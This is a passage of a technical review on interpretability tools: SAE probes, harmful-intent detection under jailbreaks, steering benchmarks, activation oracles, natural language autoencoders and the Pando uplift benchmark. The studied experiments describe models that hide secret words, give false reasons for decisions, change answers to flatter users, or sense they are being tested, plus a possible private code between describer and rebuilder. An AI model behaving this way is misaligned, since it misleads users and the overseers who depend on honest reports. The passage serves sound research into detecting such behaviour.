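Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes are a useful addition to ordinary ones. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence implies another, and whether a place is in Manhattan. For most of their experiments, they used activations from the last token of each text at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They built the SAE probes the way Korznikov and colleagues built theirs for the sparse-probing score, but with 16 or 128 latents instead of one. The pool of ordinary probes had five kinds, each with ten possible settings: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

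For each dataset, they picked the probe with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then added the SAE probes to the pool and repeated the selection. With $P$ for the standard probes and $p^*(\cdot)$ for the probe that validation picks from a pool, the added value is

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(P \cup \{\text{SAE probes}\})\big) - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(P)\big),$$

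where AUC is the same measure as AxBench's detection score.

Adding a method to a pool of baselines and using validation data to choose the best one for each task measures added value better than a head-to-head comparison, because a method can lose on average and still be worth having. Suppose a standard probe scores 0.90 on each of ten tasks, while an SAE probe scores 0.99 on one and 0.80 on the others. The SAE probe's average is lower, at 0.82, but if the validation data show which task suits it, the pool's average rises from 0.90 to 0.909. A method can also win often without adding anything. If two probes are equally good and differ only by luck, each will win about half the tasks, but someone who already has one gains nothing by adding the other. Selecting on validation data is essential because if researchers picked the winner by its test score, adding any method could raise the result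 but never lower it.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, validation picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. That is no great surprise, since ordinary probes do well when they have plenty of data. SAE latents were supposed to help in harder conditions, where a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents might be less easily misled. Kantamneni and colleagues tried four:

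- Scarce data, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Class imbalance, with between 5% and 95% of examples positive.
- Label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped.
- Distribution shift, with test examples that differ from the training examples, for instance because they are in another language.

SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement with scarce data, class imbalance, label noise or distribution shift. With scarce or imbalanced data, the team selected an SAE probe by validation score on up to 40 datasets, but test scores didn't improve, so most of those wins were ties or luck. Under label noise and distribution shift, the validation data were as corrupted or unrepresentative as the training data, so the team had to compare one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average in both settings.

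A latent that looks perfect on one dataset can fail when the data shifts. One task was to tell whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the test examples were in French. It was active on the English phrase but not on the French one, so "mentions of living rooms" described it well only for English text.

Selecting one probe per task from a pool never combines probes, so it would miss a technique that scores poorly alone but supplies information the baseline lacks. Conditional probing is a better test for such information. The selection is also nearly arbitrary with very little data. When Kantamneni and colleagues had only two or three examples, they had to choose by the score on the training examples. They acknowledge that having several SAE probes in the pool gives more chances for one to win on validation data by luck,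 but SAE probes also did worse in their direct comparisons.

### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some wrapped in jailbreaks such as role-play. They also included harmless requests made to look harmful, such as counting the words in a dangerous-sounding text. The final test used prompts from different sources, with different jailbreaks and disguises.

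A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit it and also worked on new prompts of the familiar kinds, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem is that the SAE discards information. Smith and colleagues trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. These scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or that spurious patterns have their own latents, which a sparse probe can pick up as easily as the real signal.

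Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might not win this kind of test. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't really a claim about SAEs. He would accept a test in which people read the latents' descriptions and remove the irrelevant latents. His objection is fair if the experiment is meant to test whether SAE latents match the model's features, but it is a weaker defence of SAEs as practical tools, since anyone who wants to detect harmful requests can use the linear probe.

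Because the baseline was near-perfect, the experiment also couldn't have shown an advantage for SAEs, only that they do worse or no better on this task. Besides this experiment, DeepMind's team cited negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, along with known defects of SAEs.

### Recursive Feature Machines

A different technique has done better against linear probes, though by less than its headline results suggest. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs) to find directions for chosen concepts. *Science* published a later version of the work in February 2026. The method needs labelled prompts, sometimes as few as 64, and works as follows:

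1. Fit a predictor $f$ that judges a new activation by its distance from the labelled ones.
2. Compute the gradient of $f$ at each of the $n$ labelled activations $h_i$ and average the products
$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top}.$$
3. Measure distance again, now as $\sqrt{(h - h')^{\top} M (h - h')}$, so that differences count for more along directions that affect the prediction.
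4. Repeat, then take the leading eigenvector of $M$, the direction along which the predictions change most, as the concept vector.

If $f$ were linear with weights $w$, its gradient would be $w$ everywhere, and the leading eigenvector of $M$ would point along $w$. The method can therefore improve on a linear probe only if the concept depends non-linearly on the activations. For detection, Beaglehole and colleagues also combine layers by projecting each layer's activation onto that layer's concept vector and training a final predictor on all the projections.

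The table gives the accuracy (%) of the best variants on hallucination benchmarks, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The linear column includes linear and logistic regression, with or without combining layers.

| Benchmark | Best with RFM | Best linear | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 93.8 | 93.5 | 65.2 |
| HaluEval, transfer to general questions | 84.6 | 84.0 | 65.2 |
| FAVA | 68.4 | 66.1 | 66.9 |
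| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2 | 68.6 | 46.2 |

A variant with RFM came first every time, but its leads over linear methods were small. On the last two benchmarks, they were well within the reported margins of error of about 4 to 6 points. Combining layers usually helped more than switching to RFM. On the transfer test, combining layers raised linear regression from 78.6% to 84.0%, while using RFM instead in both stages gave 83.7%. RFM's strongest result against linear methods was on the same test with a single layer, where it scored 82.0%, compared with 78.6% for linear regression and 71.0% for logistic regression.

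The probes' large leads over GPT-4o partly reflect the value of training data, because the probes learned from each benchmark's labelled examples while GPT-4o only had a prompt. A newer model would also be a stronger baseline. GPT-4o's results on the first two benchmarks are identical, including the margins of error, which could be a copying mistake.

Beaglehole and colleagues also steered models towards concepts such as Shakespearean English and particular programming languages, and towards several concepts at once. They report that earlier methods, which find a direction by contrasting pairs of prompts, failed on some of these. But a prompt can also ask for Shakespearean English, and AxBench's results suggest that the method needs to outperform prompting, not just those earlier methods.

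### The reply to AxBench

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because it relied on bad descriptions of latents. They labelled latents using Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured how well its activity on a post predicted each tag. They kept tags with at least 50 posts and latents that seemed likely to affect the output, then took the best 50 pairs of latent and tag from each forum. They tested these pairs on two layers of Gemma-2-9B using AxBench's scoring.

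On several forums, the SAE latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. This is a large improvement for SAEs, which scored 0.14–0.19 on Gemma-2-9B in that benchmark, compared with about 0.6 for LoRA and 1.07 for prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their procedure on one of the two layers and seven of the eleven forums, and held out the rest. They acknowledge that prompting still steered better, and their method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

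The comparison with LoRA was uneven. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on the new labels, and the prompting score rose too, perhaps because a tag such as "baseball" is simpler than many automatic descriptions. But they took the LoRA score from AxBench, which had used the old labels, and LoRA might also have improved with simpler ones. They also selected the most promising latents, while AxBench had sampled its concepts from the published list. The selected latents steered better than random ones even with their original descriptions, so part of the gain came from the selection.

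The most important missing baseline is difference of means. The new procedure needs at least 50 tagged posts for each label, which are enough to compute a difference-of-means vector directly. AxBench's score for that method is lower than the new SAE scores, but it was also measured on the old concepts. The claim in the paper's title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines has not been tested with both methods using the same labels.

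Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, whereas they chose one for each. But AxBench reports choosing the strength separately for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more data in their search, with 20 instructions for each latent instead of 10.

The reply is more convincing when it argues that the labels are correct. SAE steering came close to prompting on the rating for the concept alone, so turning up a latent labelled "baseball" usually makes the model write about baseball. The remaining gap is mostly due to damage to the rest of the answer. With its "China" latent turned up, the model responded to a request for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which earned full marks for the concept and none for following the instruction. The judge also rated the concept too low in some answers. With a "cavalry" latent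 turned up, the model brought a horse into a sentence about a chicken, and the judge gave it zero for the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow prompts. That objection is reasonable if the claim is that a latent has the right label, since prompting gives no evidence about the latent. But prompting is still a fair baseline if the claim is that SAEs are a good way to control a model. The gap between prompting and SAE steering may also widen as models improve. In AxBench, the score for prompting rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for SAE steering stayed at about 0.16 on both.

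### When nobody has a label

All these comparisons start with a concept somebody has already named, and *Position* (2025), a paper defending SAEs, argues that this is why SAEs do badly in them. People who want to detect or steer a known concept can collect examples and train a probe, but people trying to find out what is biasing a model have nothing to label yet. An auditor could look through the active latents for unsuspected biases, and a medical researcher could look for patterns in patients' records that predict an illness. One commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113-dataset study, agrees that the study's results matter little to someone who only wanted SAEs for discovery.

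There is some evidence for this use. Before the harmful-intent experiment, one of the latents that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The DeepMind team removed this and other accidental differences before training any probes, so the linear probe's excellent score is partly due to the SAE. The team doubts it would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

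Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes, then found that a baseline could match them. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, one of the best latents responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. They later ran an ordinary logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most to punctuation. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single latent and a logistic regression both revealed many wrong labels. But the latent classified the mislabelled sentences considerably better than the logistic regression, which had learned from the wrong labels.

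These checks are a little unfair to SAEs. The researchers already knew what to look for when they tried the baseline, and a list of tokens that includes many full stops is easier to interpret if you already suspect full stops. A fairer test would give the SAE to one group and the baseline to another, with neither knowing the answer. The logistic regression also needed labels showing which texts were human. Without labels, the natural baselines are clustering and a language model that reads the texts and proposes patterns. In the same discussion as Marks, one contributor grouped SAEs with clustering and thought it unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that don't need a model's internals.

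Marks sees more promise in cases where people know the concept but can't collect data that isolate it. In one case, a classifier guesses people's professions from their biographies and has learned to use gender as a shortcut, because gender and profession always go together in its training data. A probe for gender trained on those data can't distinguish gender from profession. With an SAE, a person can read the descriptions of the latents and switch off the ones about gender. That worked, but deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks concedes that the task was easier than he had thought and is now less confident the method would succeed on a harder one. He still thinks the reasoning holds for shortcuts that no list of words can remove.

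## Checking methods that describe activations in words

A probe needs labelled examples, and somebody has to work out what an SAE latent stands for. Some newer methods avoid both steps by training a language model to take an activation as input and describe it in ordinary sentences. The output is much easier to read than a list of latents but harder to check, because a language model can write a plausible description using little or no information from the activation.

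### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of another model, the target. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target. They run the target on some text, take activations from one layer, and give the oracle a prompt with the layer's number, a placeholder for each activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, near the start of the oracle's network, they add the target's activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$:

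$$h \leftarrow h + \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h$, so activations from different layers are added at a similar strength. The rest of the oracle then runs as usual and generates an answer.

The oracle trains on about a million examples. Some are questions about hidden instructions the target received, such as to talk like a pirate, and others are yes-or-no questions made from existing classification datasets. In the largest group, the oracle has to write the words just before or after the text that produced the activations. These examples need no labels, but they train the oracle to recover nearby text.

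Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on copies of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma.

### Natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle needs somebody to ask the right question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic, needs no question. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the target. A describer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a rebuilder tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. One round of training works as follows:

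1. Run the target on ordinary text, take an activation $h$ from one layer, and scale it to length 1.
2. Have the describer write several different descriptions $z$ of it.
3. Have the rebuilder $R$ turn each description back into an activation, and compute the error $\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$.
4. Adjust the rebuilder by gradient descent to make the errors smaller.
5. Adjust the describer by reinforcement learning, which makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely.

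If two descriptions of the same activation lead to errors of 0.2 and 0.4, the describer learns to write more like the first. Training it requires reinforcement learning because choosing a word is a discrete step, so the gradient of the error can't pass back through the text.

Plain copies of the target don't train well, because the describer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text preceding each activation. They trained the describer to produce the summary from the activation, and the rebuilder to produce the activation from the summary. This gave an explained variance of 0.3–0.4, which the loop above raised to 0.6–0.8.

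Training to reduce the error doesn't reward descriptions for being readable or true. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the error kept falling. To check the final version for a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The rebuilder did only slightly worse, so most of the information it used was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

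The describer could also lower the error by quoting the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested how well quoting alone works on Qwen3-8B by giving a rebuilder the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. The rebuilder reached an explained variance of 0.64. A good rebuilding score is therefore weak evidence that a description contains anything beyond the text.

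### The text and the describer's own knowledge

Suppose the target reads "United States" and an oracle, asked about the currency, answers "dollar". The target may have retrieved "dollar" and the oracle read it from the activation, or the oracle may have recovered "United States" and supplied the currency itself. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a blog post on the same work as the paper, gives a subtler example. The target may have represented several details about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and the oracle may make that inference itself.

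*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether benchmarks for methods that describe activations in words require activations. It calls information privileged if it is available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. The paper studies Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model's prompt without further training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a forerunner of activation oracles, which trains the model to answer questions about activations. Earlier work had tested both on facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, with no activation.

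On Llama-3.1-8B, this text-only baseline averaged 64%, the same as LIT, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral-8B, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Patchscopes scored lowest on both models even though it produced one answer per layer and its result counted as correct if any of those answers was right.

Li and colleagues next tested whether the activations contain enough of the text to make this shortcut possible. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to recover the input text from activations at layer 15, then gave only the recovered text to an ordinary Llama and asked the same questions. With activations from every token, this approach also averaged 64%. They write that inversion always scores higher when both methods use a single layer, but their figures show LIT ahead on both questions about athletes, by 83% to 76% for the sport and 68% to 58% for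 the position. The experiment shows that recovered text is enough for most of the score, but not that LIT gets its answers by recovering the text.

### Giving the target facts that the describer lacks

To test where the describer's answers came from, Li and colleagues invented people, gave each one a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. When these details fitted the stereotypes that go with each name, LIT averaged 33% and the text-only baseline 15%, but when the researchers shuffled the details among the people, LIT fell to 3.5%. The describer's answers also matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it had mostly been guessing from the names rather than reading the activations.

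In another version, the details were fictional too, not just the people. The table shows the accuracy (%), averaged over the six kinds of detail, according to which model had learned the details.

| Which model had learned the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 35 | 24 |
| Only the describer | 37 | 27 |

The zeros are weaker evidence against the describer than they appear, because it would have had to produce invented names it had never encountered. Li and colleagues argue that the last row should also be zero if the descriptions were faithful, but that is too strict. Each detail had at most ten possible values in these tests, so a describer that has learned the values will sometimes produce the right one by chance. Comparing the last two rows is more informative. Teaching the target the facts didn't raise either score, so there is no sign that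 the describer used what the target had learned. However, a linear probe averaged only 25% when both models had learned the facts, so the facts may have been hard to read from these activations by any method.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their more broadly trained oracles and 100 invented people who liked real things, such as pizza. The target's prompt contained only "My name is" and a name. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained copy to about 14%. Often only three to five people shared a given detail, so guessing would be right about 3–5% of the time. The extra correct answers can't come from the text or from facts the oracle already had. But the fine-tuned models could answer more than 80% of such questions when asked directly, so the oracle recovered only a small part of what they had learned. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%,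 but trained and untrained versions did about equally well.

### Text inversion in activation oracles

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) say "text inversion" when an oracle answers by paraphrasing text recovered from near the activation. They tested the released Qwen3 oracles on three tasks where text inversion cannot help, and the oracles performed at or near chance on all three.

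In one task, Qwen had to solve arithmetic problems without writing out any steps, and the oracle had to predict each answer from Qwen's activations before Qwen gave it. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer blog post on the same experiments, reports that the oracle's guesses included "10" and "12" for every problem, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369. In another task, the oracle had to distinguish honest answers from cases where Qwen had changed its answer to please the user but justified it without mentioning the user. Its AUROC was 0.60 at best.

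The third task came closest to holding the text constant. The researchers gave Qwen complete problems and versions of them with a piece of information missing, then found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that Qwen wrote in response to both versions. The oracle received activations from those phrases only. It gave the same verdict for both versions on 53 of the 54 phrases and never identified what was missing.

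These failures would be stronger evidence against the oracle if another method had succeeded on the same activations. The researchers trained a probe to detect the changed answers, and it scored 0.77, but they tested it on its training data. For the neutral phrases, nobody checked that the missing information was still readable at that point. The oracle may have missed a difference in the activations, or there may have been little difference to find.

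The same phrase can also have different activations in different contexts, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The researchers took cases in which the oracle had correctly explained why Qwen was about to reconsider its answer. They then planted a different mistake earlier in the reasoning and left the probed tokens, such as ". Wait,", unchanged. In one case the oracle's answer switched correctly from algebraic identities to checking the last digit, but the words "units digit" appeared just before the probed tokens. Each time the oracle switched correctly in the 15 edited cases, it repeated a nearby keyword in this way.

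On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle could answer from its own knowledge instead of from the activation. When asked what Qwen was hiding about the Tiananmen Square protests or Falun Gong, it sometimes revealed more without an activation than with one. The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen, so it already has the facts, and the fine-tuning seems to have weakened its censorship. Jakkli and colleagues want a run without activations to become a standard check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) instead addresses the problem in training, with examples that text inversion can't solve, and reports modest reductions in vagueness and invented answers.

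### Identical text, different secret words

The clearest evidence that descriptions can go beyond the text comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took four open models with published NLAs and fine-tuned three copies of each to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The describers had been trained only on the original models. The researchers gave all three copies of a model the same prompts, which asked for the secret but contained none of the words, and generated a description at every token.

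At these positions, 12–25% of the descriptions contained the copy's own word, while at most 2.8% contained another copy's word. At the same token of the same question, the description mentioned moon trivia for one copy, word associations with "ship" for the second, and vocabulary about snow and ice for the third.

Neither text inversion nor the describer's general knowledge can explain this, because the text and the describer were the same for all three copies. There are six ways to pair three copies with three words. If the descriptions had nothing to do with the secrets, the probability that the right pairing would come out ahead for all four models would be at most $(1/6)^4$, or about 1 in 1,300.

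The result shows that a description can contain something present only in the target's internal state. It doesn't show that the describer can recognise that the target is hiding the word, since a description can mention the moon without mentioning a secret. A secret word may also be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow topic creates strong biases in activations, which simple tools can reveal. Torrielli and colleagues didn't compare the descriptions with a logit lens on the same models, so the experiment doesn't show that an NLA was needed to find the words.

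Steering can also change a model's activations while leaving its text almost unchanged. When Jakkli and colleagues weakly steered Qwen towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change, but a language model that read the output did not.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied whether descriptions reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. The descriptions mentioned tests more often on evaluations than in ordinary use, and usually less often after the researchers made the prompts more realistic. The text differs in both comparisons, so text inversion could explain the results. The researchers got better evidence by steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test. This changed how often the descriptions mentioned tests, in the expected direction, on all six evaluations, including exam questions where Claude's answers never mentioned a test. However, the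 steered model still wrote its own answers, so steering may have changed the text too, and a direction that researchers add may be easier to read than a suspicion that the model forms itself.

### When a description beats the text

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. They gave it either the text or NLA descriptions of its own activations from four to eight random positions in the text. They tried 32 wordings of each question, and Qwen did better with the descriptions than with the text for almost all of them.

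If the descriptions only passed on the text for Qwen to answer from, Qwen should have done at least as well with the full text. It did worse, which rules out this simplest form of text inversion. The text did contain the information, however, because Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was with the descriptions.

Bazzani and Mossing conclude that Qwen has latent knowledge of these attributes, which it uses to predict text but can't report when asked. That is plausible, since an author's age or native language affects which words come next. But the describer could also have inferred the attributes itself. Before the rebuilding loop, it learned from descriptions in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the properties of a passage most useful for predicting the next words, which gave it some practice at such inferences. A fair baseline would be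 a copy of Qwen trained to write the same descriptions from the text instead of the activations. If its descriptions helped just as much, the gain would come from the training.

The same paper includes a test that depends more directly on the target's behaviour. It measures whether a description reveals that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, which depends on what Qwen would have answered without the hint. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a separate finding that such tools did not improve predictions of the effect of prompt edits. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

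### Invented content

Descriptions also contain wrong details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from NLA descriptions and compare them with the text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training. Many of the errors were related to the passage's subject. A description of a passage about Korean historical records, for example, mentioned a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" that the passage didn't cite. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names and quotations.

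Two other signs helped to separate true claims from false ones. Claims that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also increased the rebuilder's error more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to settle individual cases. Repetition can mislead too, because all the descriptions come from one describer and can share its biases, as when the oracle consistently answered "10" and "12" to every arithmetic problem.

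More importantly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these signs only on claims about the text. Nobody knows the right answer for a claim such as "the model suspects a test". A false claim about the text can also contain correct information about the model. In Torrielli and colleagues' example, the claim that the text contained trivia about the moon was false, but the mention of the moon correctly identified the secret word.

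This makes it risky to train describers only for accuracy about the text. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training phase in which a judge rewarded claims that matched the text and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but the describer became worse at mentioning concepts injected by steering. The judge would have counted those concepts as errors, which may explain the decline. The same training didn't noticeably reduce the recovery of secret words. When the researchers used such a reward throughout training, descriptions made fewer false claims, mainly because they became vague.

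### A fair test

Each of these experiments leaves open at least one explanation that better controls could exclude. A test that excludes the text and the describer's knowledge together needs several copies of one model that differ in a known way, the same text for all of them, and a describer that has learned about none of the differences. It could run as follows:

1. Train the describer on the original model and make no further changes to it.
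2. Fine-tune $K$ copies of the original, each on a different fact, assigned at random. Mix in ordinary chat data so that the fact doesn't dominate everything the copy does.
3. Check that each copy's behaviour depends on its fact, and that a probe or a patch can find the fact at the positions to be described. Without this step, a failure may only mean that the information wasn't there.
4. Give every copy identical text that doesn't mention any of the facts, and describe the same positions, without using the copies' own replies.
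5. Have a judge who doesn't know which copy produced a description decide which facts it mentions.

With $p_{ij}$ for the share of descriptions of copy $i$ that mention fact $j$, the score is

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i p_{ii} - \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij}.$$

The subtraction removes the effect of the describer's habits. If the describer mentions the moon in 30% of its descriptions of all three copies and never mentions the other words, both averages are 10% and $D$ is zero. In Torrielli and colleagues' experiment, $D$ was at least 9 percentage points. With a single original model, three copies allow only six pairings of copies with words, so luck alone would produce a perfect result one time in six. Five copies allow 120 pairings, which lowers that chance to 1 in 120.

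A describer's weights can easily, by accident, already contain the information it is supposed to read from the activations. For one audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the NLA from a model organism, a model that researchers had trained in earlier work to have a known flaw, so the describer's starting weights already contained that flaw. Running the same describer on activations from the original model, before it was trained to have the flaw, would show how often the describer mentions the flaw when the activations can't contain it.

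Fine-tuning several copies takes work, and Li and colleagues suggest an easier version for an existing describer and target that answer the same question differently. If the describer switches from its usual answer to the target's when it receives the target's activations, this is evidence that it used them. The text-only and no-activation runs are still necessary, because the describer might have changed its answer for some other reason.

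The choice of fact determines how far a good result generalises. A secret word is a single concept that the copy repeatedly represented during training. An auditor is more likely to look for a goal or a false belief that affects only some of a model's behaviour, so the test should also use copies that differ in such goals and beliefs. It should also include pairs of copies trained on the same fact from different random starts, because any consistent difference between their descriptions must come from something other than the fact.

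## Measuring whether the method helps an investigator

To learn whether a technique helps investigators, researchers have to compare those who have it with those who don't. A description that names a copy's secret word contains information about that copy, but an investigator might have found the word faster by asking the model a few clever questions.

### Uplift

Suppose an investigator attempts $N$ tasks, such as working out what is wrong with each of $N$ models, and scores $s_i^{\text{with}}$ on task $i$ with the technique and $s_i^{\text{without}}$ without it. The uplift is the average difference:

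$$\text{uplift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s_i^{\text{with}} - s_i^{\text{without}}\big).$$

The comparison is fair only if the investigators, tasks and budgets are the same. The budget is whatever limits the work, such as time, money or the number of questions asked of the model. If reading a tool's output takes an hour, the investigator without the tool should have that hour for other work.

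People can't attempt the same task twice, because they know the answer the second time. Human studies therefore need separate groups of similar skill, and skilled auditors are scarce. Most recent experiments use language models as investigators, since a model can start each attempt with no memory of the last.

An accurate technique may not help an investigator if its output repeats what the model's answers already show, or if the investigator ignores the output. The technique can even make the investigator do worse if its output distracts them from a better approach.

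Positive uplift can mislead too. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pando* that many models will reveal the behaviour under study if prompted well, so a white-box tool may seem to have extracted something from the internals when it only made up for poor prompting. They call this the elicitation confounder, and they built a benchmark that controls how much a model reveals about itself.

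### Models that explain themselves well, badly or not at all

Each model in Pando makes yes-or-no decisions about whether to buy a car, whether to choose a film or whether a request breaks a policy. Each input has ten fields, five with two possible values and five with numbers. A randomly drawn decision tree using one to four of these fields determines the correct answer. In one example, the answer is yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

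Zhong and colleagues trained copies of Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples each until they followed their trees at least 95% of the time. A third of the models also learned to give the true reasons for their answers. Another third learned to give false reasons, such as "because the user is unauthorised", taken from a different tree that shared no fields with their own. The rest were not trained to explain their answers. There are 720 models in total, 20 for each combination of three tasks, four tree sizes and three explanation conditions.

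The investigator, GPT-5.1, sees ten inputs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, one tool's output on the same inputs. It writes a rule that fits this evidence, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of the model's answers on the new inputs that the rule predicts.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten labelled examples, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. For the best possible predictors,

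$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D, V, W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D, V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

The quantity $I$ is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which $W$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already has everything else. Its unit here is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

We can prove this by considering someone who thinks the answer is yes with probability $p$. They will guess the more likely answer and be right with probability $\tfrac12 + |p - \tfrac12|$. If the tool changes $p$ to $q$, that probability can't rise by more than $|q - p|$. Pinsker's inequality limits $|q - p|$ to the square root of half the divergence between the two beliefs, and averaging that divergence over all cases gives $I$.

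For a gain of 5 percentage points, the bound requires $0.05 \le \sqrt{I/2}$, so $I$ must be at least $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$ nats per answer, far less than the 0.69 nats in the outcome of a fair coin toss. A tool can achieve the gain with almost exactly this much information. If an investigator considers two answers equally likely and the tool makes one 55% likely, it supplies 0.00501 nats and raises accuracy by 5 points. But a tool can also supply more information without raising accuracy. Suppose the investigator is 90% sure of an answer, and the tool changes this to 85% or 95% with equal probability. The tool supplies about 0.0145 nats, nearly three times as much, but accuracy stays the same because the investigator's best guess never changes.

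### Which tools raised accuracy

The table shows accuracy (%) for each kind of explanation. Only the investigator in the second row reads the explanations. Zhong and colleagues get them by starting the model's reply with its answer and the word "because" and letting the model continue. RelP (relevance patching) is a gradient method that changes how gradients pass back through some parts of the network. The last column measures how well the investigator's rule names the right fields in models with no training in explanation. It is the harmonic mean of the share of named fields that are correct and the share of correct fields that are named.

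| Evidence besides the ten examples | No explanation | True | False | Right fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

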